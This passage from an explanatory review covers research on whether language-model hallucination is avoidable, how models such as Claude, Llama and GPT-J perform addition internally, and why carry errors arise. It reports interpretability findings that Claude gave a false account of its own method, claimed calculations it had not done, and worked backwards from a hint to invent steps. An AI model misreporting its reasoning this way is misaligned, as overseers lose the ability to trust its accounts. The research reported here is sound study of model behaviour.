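That example works against the argument. The value of 1 × 2 follows from the two statements by deduction, so a system can go beyond what it has stored without any risk. Induction, as in the turkey's case, does carry risk, but a system can state its conclusion as an uncertain prediction, which may be wrong without being a confabulation. The open-world argument does establish that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of a system's unqualified assertions about cases unlike any it has met, but it doesn't establish how often those assertions will be wrong.

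### When a model's parts compete

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the obstacle inside the model. Karpowicz pictures an answer as the outcome of an auction, in which components such as attention heads each hold partial knowledge and bid to influence the output. An ideal answer would have four properties:

- The components report truthfully what they know.
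- The answer carries no more confidence than the components supplied.
- Every relevant component contributes.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

According to the theorem, no way of combining the components' reports can secure all four when the components compete over a fact they all hold. This rests on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, with confidence in place of money. The Green–Laffont theorem shows that a scheme that makes people report their preferences truthfully and then picks the best outcome cannot in general also balance its budget.

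Karpowicz finds a similar imbalance when components report probabilities, as long as they give different probabilities to the token that actually comes next. For example, if two components give that token probabilities of 20 and 80 per cent, their losses, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability, are 1.61 and 0.22, which average 0.92. A combined forecast of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69, which is lower than that average. If both components had said 50 per cent, there would be no gap. In a third version, based on the transformer architecture that language models use, there is always a gap under the chosen accounting rule, but its size depends on how one divides the model into components.

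This does not show that models must state falsehoods. Karpowicz defines hallucination as excess confidence and says that an answer can have it and still be correct. In one of the paper's examples, a model has information that two countries were holding talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but has no information about the outcome. It could invent a deal that cut tariffs by 15 per cent, or it could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it does not know how the talks ended. Karpowicz grants that the second reply is truthful and uses the information the model has, and objects only that users may find it irritating.

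The paper also shows that if someone outside the model supplies a body of evidence, a program can under certain conditions check whether an answer stays within what the evidence implies. This check would catch an unfaithful summary, but not a false statement in the evidence.

### A program that never confabulates

A simple program described in OpenAI's preprint is a counterexample to the claim that confabulation is inevitable. It looks up some answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, in a fixed table, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the table is correct and the calculator works, the program never confabulates.

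The program also counts as a language model under the definitions in both the diagonal argument and the reply to it, since it always returns a text. The impossibility theorem therefore applies to it. But in the actual world, all its supposed hallucinations would be answers of "I don't know".

The table needs to hold facts that stay the same, such as the symbol for gold, and not ones that change, such as the name of a prime minister. China's capital was once Chang'an, so a table from that time would now be wrong. Bowen Xu classes this as outdated knowledge instead of hallucination, but the user would still read a false statement with no sign of doubt.

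The calculator lets the program correctly answer far more sums than anyone could store in a table, because the same few rules work for all of them. No rule gives a person's birthday, so the program can give only the birthdays in its table. It avoids confabulation by declining nearly everything that people use chatbots for, such as summarizing a letter or suggesting why a car won't start.

Developers can choose a point between this program and a chatbot that always guesses by setting how confident a model must be before it answers, with a higher threshold leaving more questions unanswered. Even a well-calibrated model makes some errors at 99 per cent confidence, so only a threshold of 100 per cent would guarantee none. At that threshold, a model that learned its facts from examples would answer very few questions.

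Confabulation can be easier to avoid in a less capable model. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Valid output and the full range of it

Coverage can also mean variety, or how much of the range of valid text a model can produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study this as a game without probabilities. A "language" is an infinite set of texts, which can be thought of as all the valid ones. An adversary secretly picks a language K from a known list of candidates and reveals its members one at a time, so that each one eventually appears. After each reveal, an algorithm must produce a text that the adversary has not yet revealed. Nobody tells the algorithm whether its output is valid. It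 succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to K.

Working out which language K is would be harder, and often impossible, as Mark Gold showed in 1967. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. The adversary has revealed every number from −5 to 20. If the algorithm concludes that K starts at −5, the adversary can reveal −6, wait for the algorithm to conclude that K starts there, and then reveal −7. An algorithm that never concluded that K has a starting point would fail whenever K had one. Producing valid numbers is still easy, because any integer larger than those already revealed must be in K.

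Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that valid generation is possible for every countable list, meaning any list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the method. At each step, the algorithm keeps a chain of candidates that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before it, and draws its output from the last one it has reached. Any candidate listed before K that lacks some member of K drops out once the adversary reveals that member. After finitely many steps, K is in the chain and every later candidate in it is contained in K, so the output is valid.

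The guarantee allows any finite number of errors first, and the algorithm cannot determine whether it has made its last one. With a finite list of candidates, one can say in advance how many examples are enough. The output can also become very narrow, because the chain may shrink to ever thinner parts of K. In the integer example, an algorithm that only names larger numbers will never produce anything below the smallest number it has seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early errors to hallucination and the later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a small part of the variety in its data.

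*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that they left open whether the trade-off was necessary. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) addressed the question in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. OpenAI's preprint summarizes the resulting theory as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or be unable to produce some valid output. In the integer example, this is because a model that could produce all of K and nothing else would have to determine whether −6 belongs to K, which no finite set of examples can settle.

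The trade-off is milder if the algorithm has to produce only a good share of K. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites a result by Kleinberg and Wei that for any countable list, an algorithm can stop making errors after finitely many steps and still produce at least half of K over time. Half is the most anyone can guarantee, because the algorithm isn't allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, which could make up the other half. With the integers, for instance, the algorithm can safely fill any gaps between the lowest and highest numbers it has seen.

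Panigrahi and colleagues also ask what happens if the algorithm may keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages that an algorithm can handle at that rate but at no lower one. They also construct a collection for which valid generation is possible but covers only a vanishing share of K. Allowing more errors does not increase that share, so a model that makes things up more freely does not always produce more variety. But these collections are all uncountable, meaning they cannot be listed even in an infinite sequence. Any collection of languages that people could describe in words or computer code is countable, so Kleinberg and Wei's result is more relevant in practice.

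### Where the two sides disagree

Kalai and colleagues conclude in *Nature* that hallucination results from training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Other papers have "inevitable" or "impossibility" in their titles, but the two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Kalai and colleagues accept that some questions will always be unanswerable, and OpenAI states that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent. Xu and colleagues, on the other side, accept that a model that stays silent does not hallucinate.

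The papers disagree about whether declining to answer is a failure. Xu and colleagues show that no model can learn from examples alone to answer every question correctly, whatever the truth happens to be. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer. Bowen Xu and Karpowicz accept that a model can decline, but they count this as a different kind of failure, either to generalize or to give the best available answer. If confabulation means a false or unsupported statement made without any sign of doubt, Kalai and colleagues have the stronger argument.

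The claim that hallucinations are avoidable also rests on an unproven assumption. OpenAI says they are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. But abstaining prevents an error only if the model is uncertain about it, and models make some errors consistently and with high confidence. The table-and-calculator program avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on an assessment of its own knowledge. These results neither show that a model with a chatbot's range could always recognize its own errors nor rule it out for the questions people actually ask.

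| What one might want to eliminate | Can it be zero? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing answers from a model in every possible world | No | The model learns only from examples, and abstaining counts as an error |
| Errors on questions like those in training | As close to zero as desired | All training answers are correct, and there is an impractically large number of them |
| False generalizations about unfamiliar cases | No guarantee | The system has to commit to an answer |
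| Confidence beyond what a model's parts supplied | No | The parts compete over a shared fact or disagree about the outcome; the answer may still be true |
| Invented one-off facts from a base model | No | The model is well calibrated, and enough facts appear only once in its training data |
| Invalid output from a model that can produce everything valid | No, for many collections of languages | The model sees only valid examples |
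| Invalid output after some finite time | Yes | The list of candidate languages is countable; the output may be narrow |
| Confabulated answers from a fixed table | Yes | The entries are correct and do not go out of date, and the program declines all other questions |
| Wrong sums | Yes | The right numbers reach a working calculator, and the model copies the result correctly |

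## How does a language model add two numbers?

Sums follow a rule, so a language model has no statistical reason to get them wrong in the way it gets a stranger's birthday wrong. But nobody programmed it to add. Researchers have found that models answering without a calculator or written steps use a method that doesn't closely resemble either a memorized table or the school method of adding columns from right to left and carrying. Memorizing the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 would take only a small table, and training text contains many of them, but there are about 800 billion pairs of six-digit numbers.

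A model passes its input through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32. In each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and then a block of neurons (units that each compute one number) transforms the information at each token. When the model reads "36+59=", the final token starts with no information about either number. By the last layer, its activations have to favour "95", so the addition must happen in between.

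Probes give a rough idea of when each step happens. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained a separate probe on each layer of the chat version of Llama 3 8B, at the last token before the answer. Probes for carries began to improve around layer 14 and were almost always right by layer 19. Probes for the total were also near perfect by layer 19, but they only had to distinguish ten neighbouring totals, such as 500 to 509, so the last digit was enough. The correct answer first became the model's top candidate between layers 23 and 31.

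This suggests that the middle layers do the arithmetic and the later layers turn the result into a token. But the model may not use the information a probe can read, so other researchers have traced the computation and interfered with it.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", using the same method that revealed its known-entity circuit. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a "replacement model" (described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*), which imitates the neurons' output using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They diagram the strongest links between the active features as a hypothesis about Claude, which they can test by changing the same features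 in Claude itself.

For 36 + 59, the diagram has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates another for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit exactly. A feature for numbers ending in 9 activates a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

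Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The feature for 6 and 9, which Lindsey and colleagues call a "lookup table" feature, works like one entry in the addition table that children learn. So Claude has memorized a table for single digits, not for whole sums. The diagram has no carrying step. In the school method, the 15 from the units column adds one to the tens. Here the estimate already takes account of both whole numbers, so it can supply the right tens digit without a carry. The estimate has to be fairly good, because an error of more than 5 would make the answer wrong by 10.

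The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it is active where the model has to predict when a measurement will end. The measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so a likely answer is minute 45. The feature is also active in a table of costs that rise by a fairly steady amount, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

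A model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. When Claude completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push it towards writing "9". Other features indicate that a multiplication is still to come, so the 9 also feeds into the computation that produces 27.

This is good evidence that the model has not simply stored each sum in its usual wording. Researchers still don't know how it recognizes that a citation calls for addition. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes.

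### Numbers as positions on circles

A network needs a way to represent "ends in 6" and "about 36" that lets it combine them. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave each number from 0 to 360 to GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion weights, and looked for patterns in its activations. Much of the activity repeated at regular intervals, especially every 2, 5 and 10 numbers.

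A repeating pattern can be drawn as a circle. With a period of 10, the numbers 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart, and 10 returns to the position of 0. In general, the number n lies at the angle

θ = 360° × n / T

where T is the period. To add two numbers, one adds their angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 has the same position as 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 has the same position as 9, at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. The full turn corresponds to the ten that a pupil would carry, and this circle loses it.

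Other circles supply the rest of the answer:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Sum, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

Models probably use several circles because the largest one would be enough only if they could read it exactly. On that circle, 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could make a model mix them up, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. Using several circles resembles the way Claude combines a rough size with an exact last digit, though the evidence comes from different models.

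Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that part of the activity increases steadily with the number. Adding this straight line to the circles gives a shape they call a generalized helix. To test whether GPT-J uses it, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with a helix built for the right one. At the most effective layer, inserting the right number's actual activations raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 on average. The helix raised it by 7.21, although it describes each number with 9 values, compared with 4,096 in the activations. A smooth curve with the same number of terms as the helix raised it by 3.09.

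In their account, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the final token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into an answer. They call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name taken from earlier work on very small networks.

The least certain part is the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use an identity from trigonometry,

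cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but they could not isolate this calculation in the model. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models they studied. And GPT-J gets only 80.5 per cent of sums below 100 + 100 right, so whatever clock it has is not a very accurate one.

### A bag of heuristics?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern in the numbers or the result. One neuron might respond to results between 200 and 290, and another to results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The paper classifies one neuron in layer 30 as serving results from 4 to 6, and the number tokens it favours most include "5", "005" and "05". On this view,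 no part of the model adds. Each neuron raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer usually scores highest.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds when division by 5 leaves a remainder of 4 is detecting one position on the circle with period 5. Five such neurons, one for each remainder, would cover the whole circle. Researchers would find five narrow rules if they studied these neurons individually and a circle if they studied their combined activity.

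In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) give another reason to think that the narrow rules are part of something more organized. They studied models including Llama 3 8B, which reads and writes each whole number up to 999 as one token. It has no obvious need to treat the digits separately, but it seems to. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column. For example, a neuron involved in the units column should behave similarly for 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, since both add 7 and 1 there.

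They then copied the activity of these neurons from one sum to another. While the model was working on 347 + 231, which is 578, they gave its units neurons the activity those neurons had during 261 + 512, which is 773. The answer changed to 573, with the last digit from the second sum and the other digits from the first.

The separation between digits is only partial. Across 200 pairs of sums, the transplant changed the answer in exactly the intended way in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. The circuits are also large. In Llama 3 8B, they included about 60 per cent of the neurons in the layers studied.

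Those sums all avoided carries. A further test transplanted activity from 347 + 415, where the units digits add up to 12. If the units neurons also controlled the carry, the answer should have changed from 578 to 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The neurons supplied the 2 but mostly not the carried 1, so some other mechanism presumably handles carrying.

Baeumel and colleagues examined single neurons and found the kind of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe, in the circuits where one would expect them. For example, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit, and one for even results belonged to the units circuit. This was a small, informal check, but it supports treating the heuristics as parts of a larger procedure.

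Researchers still disagree about how complete that procedure is. A full set of circles treats all numbers alike, whereas a patchy collection of rules would leave some sums covered by few rules. The helix experiment shows more order than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests, but it does not show that the order extends to every sum.

### One module for numbers, months and weekdays

The strongest evidence for a general procedure comes from questions that do not look like arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier research had shown that language models represent the months in a circle of 12 and the weekdays in a circle of 7, so the obvious guess was that Llama would go halfway round the circle of months.

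Instead it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain account from the company behind the research, calls these neurons an "addition module". Its explanation is that a model has a limited number of weights, so training favours reusing them for related tasks. (Very small networks can also change from memorizing sums to a general method as training continues.)

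To show this, Feucht and colleagues trained a search procedure to find the part of the activations that holds the answer, then copied that part from one question to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" at layer 18 into a question about months, Llama answered "February", whatever the question was. The copying worked for months about as often as Llama normally answers such questions correctly, and for weekdays and hours in at least 40 per cent of cases.

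Copying activations in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, made Llama answer 14 and never raised the probability of a month. Totals of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers when copied into a sum, so at that point Llama had not yet reduced the total to a month. The copied total appeared in over 60 per cent of cases, counting those in which Llama wrote 114 instead of 14.

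The same experiment can show where some of Llama's mistakes occur. Llama often gets questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong. When the researchers copied its activations from these wrongly answered questions into an addition problem, Llama gave the correct total (30 in this example) 63 per cent of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month.

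The module consists of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons there. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while keeping them and switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, with none for the natural cycles of 7, 12 or 24. Two of the neurons separate odd totals from even ones. Without those two, Llama became more likely to give a neighbouring answer, which supports the idea that the small circles correct the imprecision of the large ones.

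The 28 neurons are far fewer than those in Baeumel and colleagues' digit circuits, which took in more than half of each layer, but the two studies used different criteria. Baeumel and colleagues counted any neuron whose activity distinguished between digits, while Feucht and colleagues kept only those with a strong effect on the part of the activations that holds the answer. The 28 could be the core of the larger set.

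Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February, and they do not assume that other models have the same module. To steer Llama to a chosen total by adjusting the circles directly, they had to make the circles ten times their normal size. Goodfire describes its account as compelling but incomplete. Still, a loose collection of rules for particular sums seems unlikely to produce one total that works equally well as a number, an hour or a month, so Llama probably uses a general method built from many crude parts.

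### How Claude explains its answer

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The researchers traced how it had produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, with one path for the size of the answer and another for its last digit.

Claude's reply is perfectly good arithmetic, and anyone who wants to check that 36 + 59 = 95 can use it. As a report of how the model got the answer, it is a confabulation. Anthropic suggests that this happens because the two abilities have different origins. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote. It had to learn to add in its head without any such guide, and nothing in training required the two to match. (People also give false accounts of their own reasoning.)

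Claude's reply may be partly true. The tracing method captures only part of the computation, and Yan's probes detected carries in another model, so something like a carry may exist in Claude too. But the two paths account for the answer without a carry, and Claude described the school method as its entire method.

A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used. A model can also know a rule well enough to state it without using it. For example, Claude can add two numbers correctly and explain correctly how carrying works, but be wrong when it says it carried to get the answer.

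An explanation that comes before the answer can also be false. Anthropic reports that when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hint. But on an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the researchers did find features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. Readers therefore can't tell from the text alone whether the model actually performed the steps it wrote.

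### Adding on the page

If a reasoning model, or a chatbot told to work step by step, writes "carry 1" while it is still working out a sum, it can then read the carry from its own text instead of computing it internally. The same words were false as an explanation of an answer Claude had already given, but written during the calculation, they could help produce the answer.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested this on Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which is less wordy than the related "Think" model. Olmo's developers have released versions from each stage of post-training, so Dalton could compare them on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Each version answered once directly and once after writing out steps.

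| Version | Right, answer only | Right, with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| After preference optimization | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the improvement in the last row is statistically significant, and it is not significantly larger than the improvement in the first row. The figures also exclude problems on which a version did not finish its answer. The final version often kept writing without stopping, so the figures include only 63 of its 128 six-digit problems and make its performance look better than it was.

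Swapping written steps between versions of the model gave a clearer result. On 100 shorter sums, the fine-tuned version got 89 right after reading its own steps and 96 after reading the final version's. The final version got 91 right with the fine-tuned version's steps and 95 with its own. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the steps the model writes more than its ability to use them.

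The steps can also make answers worse. On ten of these sums, both versions could answer correctly without any steps, but the fine-tuned version had written steps that led to a wrong answer. Given those faulty steps, the fine-tuned version answered wrongly all ten times and the final version seven times. The written steps therefore affect the answer, but the model may be copying the result they reach rather than calculating with them.

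Dalton tested whether the carries in particular matter by preventing the models from attending to chosen statements while they completed a four-digit sum. Hiding only the statement that used a carry, such as "2+4+1 (carry)", did little more damage than hiding a random statement, probably because the model could still find the carry in the line before, where it had worked it out. Hiding both lines reduced the final version's accuracy from 92.9 to 53.6 per cent, while hiding a random pair reduced it to 78.6 per cent. The fine-tuned version's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 57.1 per cent with both lines hidden, and to 89.3 per cent with a random pair hidden. Hiding both lines also changed digits in other columns, so it disrupted more than one carry.

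Dalton had much less success with carries inside the model. Just before the model began its reply, probes correctly identified whether there was a carry into a given column a little over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common case. Their accuracy was about the same before and after reinforcement learning. But three different attempts to switch a carry on or off failed, and the best produced the predicted answer in only 12.5 per cent of cases. Dalton knows of no earlier study in which researchers changed an internal carry and the rest of the sum adjusted correctly. The mechanism may be spread over many tokens and layers, or these models may not represent a carry as a separate quantity.

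In another experiment, Dalton interrupted the models' written working and asked for an immediate answer. Before the first step, the models could often give the right answer. After the first few steps they mostly could not, and their accuracy recovered only near the end. Halfway through, fewer than one run in five had settled on the right answer. The models may favour a partial result over the total when the calculation is unfinished, so Dalton does not conclude that they have lost the sum.

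## Why do wrong sums remain after addition has been learned?

A language model that adds correctly nearly all the time can still write 445 + 557 = 902. The right answer is 1002, which the column method reaches from right to left:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 7 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
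| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answer 902 has the correct units and tens digits but omits the carry from the tens column, which makes it exactly 100 too small. A model that had not learned addition would be unlikely to get this close, so the error must come from how the model applies the rule.

### Writing from the left

A pupil who starts with the units column has each carry before needing it. A model that answers directly writes the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on the units column. For example, 445 + 557 is 1002, but 445 + 554 is 999. Before writing anything, the model has to work out whether a carry from the units will pass through both the tens and the hundreds. The rough estimate of size that helps Claude add small numbers isn't enough to tell, because 999 and 1002 are almost the same size but start with different digits.

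Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, present evidence that some models, when writing a digit of a sum, take account of only the next column. They studied Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit per token, and Llama 3 8B, which writes up to three. When Mistral and Gemma were about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, probes could read the second digit from their activations much better than the third. For the third digit, the probes were right less than 24 per cent of the time at every layer, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

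When a model writes a sum from left to right, it can usually determine the carry into a digit from the next column to the right. If the digits in that column sum to 8 or less, the column cannot produce a carry, and if they sum to 10 or more, it always does. If they sum to 9, the carry depends on columns further right. In 445 + 557, the tens and hundreds digits both sum to 9, so the carries into the hundreds and thousands both depend on the units. A model that wrongly predicts no carry into the hundreds starts its answer with 9. For the tens digit it needs only the units column, which produces a carry, so it writes 0 and then 2, giving 902 instead of 1002.

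Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral and Gemma on five sets of 100 sums. In three of the sets the tens digits never summed to 9, and both models got the first digit of the answer right at least 99 per cent of the time. In another set the tens digits summed to 9 and the units produced a carry, as in 246 + 155 = 401. Accuracy on the first digit fell to 77 per cent for Mistral and 81 per cent for Gemma. In the last set the tens digits summed to 9 but the units produced no carry, as in 256 + 142 = 398. Accuracy there was 71 per cent for Mistral and 86 per cent for Gemma, so the models sometimes add a carry when there is none, as well as missing real ones.

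The paper treats a sum of 9 as a coin toss and predicts 97.4 per cent accuracy on the first digit, close to the measured 94.6 to 98.0 per cent. The agreement is partly luck, because the prediction counts all 19 possible column sums as equally common. In fact 9 is the most common, and one in ten random pairs of digits adds up to it. At that frequency, a coin toss would give 95 per cent accuracy. Three of the four measured figures are higher, as expected from models that get 71 to 86 per cent of the hard cases right. These models seem to use information from beyond the next column, but only weakly.

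Llama 3 had no trouble with three-digit answers, which it writes in one token. But on six-digit sums, it often got the last digit of its first token wrong when the carry had started two columns further right, as in 111,382 + 111,634. Larger tokens had therefore moved the difficulty to the boundary between tokens without removing it. Adding more numbers at once also makes the task harder, because carries can then be larger than 1 and more column sums leave the carry uncertain. With four numbers, nine of the 37 possible column sums leave it uncertain. All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and the paper leaves open whether larger models take account of more columns.

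Earlier models showed the same pattern. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), small networks trained on arithmetic failed on 20-digit sums almost only when there were at least three carries, two of them in a row. Their wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly the first and second. The digits a model writes first depend on the most columns, and mistakes in them change the answer most.

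### A carry on the threshold

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a different account, in which the model does use the distant columns but estimates their effect imprecisely. For each column they define a "carry potential",

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, all before any carrying. The whole part of Φ is the true carry. For the hundreds column of 445 + 557,

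Φ = 9/10 + 12/100 = 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02

so the carry is 1. But if the model's estimate is off by a little and comes out at 0.99, the whole part is 0 and the carry is gone. If the potential were 1.5, an error of that size would make no difference. The thousands digit is even more delicate, because its potential is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.012 = 1.002.

Wen and colleagues call this noisy quantization, where quantization means converting a continuous quantity into whole steps. They tested it on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes one digit per token. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so no error they studied could have been caused by an earlier one. Errors were common when the potential was close to a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two. Of the wrong digits they classified, 93 per cent were off by one.

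If the estimate's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the predicted error rate is

P(error) = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

where d is the fractional part of Φ, and Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The first term covers lost carries and the second covers invented ones. The best fit was σ ≈ 0.05, and the curve accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate. With that value, a potential of 1.02 would lose its carry 34 per cent of the time, a potential of 1.1 about 2 per cent of the time, and a potential of 1.5 practically never. The figure for 445 + 557 itself is probably lower than 34 per cent, because σ depends on the task. It rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

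"Noise" is slightly misleading here, because the imprecision varies from one sum to another, not between attempts at the same sum. Wen and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, so repeating a sum would produce the same wrong digit and would not reveal the imprecision.

The two accounts disagree about sums such as 435 + 459 = 894. The tens digits sum to 8, so a model that uses only that column should not carry into the hundreds. On the other account, the potential is 0.8 + 0.14 = 0.94, and with σ at 0.05 the model would carry wrongly about 12 per cent of the time. Mistral and Gemma almost never got the first digit wrong on one of Baeumel and colleagues' easy sets, in which a carry from the units stops at the tens. That favours the lookahead account for those two models, although the set was small and most of its sums were presumably further from the threshold. The bathtub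 pattern doesn't distinguish between the accounts, since a strict one-column rule would also produce its errors near whole numbers. Both could be partly true if a column's influence on the estimate weakens with distance.

The imprecision may also come from incomplete training. Wen and colleagues examined small networks that other researchers had trained only on addition. A partly trained network showed the same bathtub pattern, with overlapping activations for neighbouring digits, while a fully trained one separated the digits more clearly. A general-purpose model, which has much more to learn than addition, may never separate them as clearly.

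### Correct digits behind wrong answers

If a model loses a carry only at the last moment, its activations should still contain some trace of the right answer. Wen and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-4B's final layer, just before it wrote a digit in the middle of the answer. The probes identified the last digit of the column's sum 98.6 per cent of the time, the incoming carry 96.8 per cent and the correct digit 94.9 per cent. They also identified the digit the model was about to write, whether or not it was correct, 98.8 per cent of the time.

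The figures come from sets that the researchers balanced separately for each quantity, and where the model is right, finding the correct digit is the same task as finding its output. They therefore don't show that the model has the right digit available in 95 per cent of its mistakes. In a stricter test, replacing the model's digits with the probe's reading corrected only 32 per cent of the wrong digits and made about 2 per cent of the right ones wrong.

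Wen and colleagues then built a consistency check from two probes, one for the column's digit sum and one for the carry potential. For the hundreds column of 445 + 557, perfect probes would give 9 and 1.02, so the carry is 1 and the digit should be 0. If the model is about to write 9, its answer is inconsistent with its own activations, and the check replaces the 9 with a 0. Because the second probe is imprecise, the researchers also tried a tolerance of 0.1, which accepts any carry that a potential between 0.92 and 1.12 could give. That range allows a carry of 0 or 1, so the check does not correct the 9.

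| | No check | Check without tolerance | Check with tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits corrected | – | 44.4% | 30.5% |
| Right digits kept | – | 94.1% | 98.1% |
| Digits right overall | 86.3% | 87.3% | 89.6% |
| Whole sums right | 28.1% | 23.2% | 32.4% |

The better version repaired fewer than a third of the wrong digits, and the stricter one left fewer whole sums correct than using no check. So the activations contain some usable information about the right answer, but much less than the probe accuracies suggest. Most of the missing information is about the carry. When the researchers supplied the true carry, 96.0 per cent of digits were right, compared with 90.5 per cent when they supplied the true column sum.

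It is also uncertain whether the model uses the quantity these probes read. Wen and colleagues changed the output from 4 to 5 by pushing the activations towards the next higher carry, and borderline cases needed a smaller push than secure ones. But they did this in the final layer, where a push towards the activations typical of 5 probably makes an output of 5 more likely, whatever the direction represents. Dalton's failed attempts to switch carries inside Olmo 3 are another reason for caution.

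### How errors add up over length

Even a very reliable step fails eventually if a task repeats it often enough. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step,

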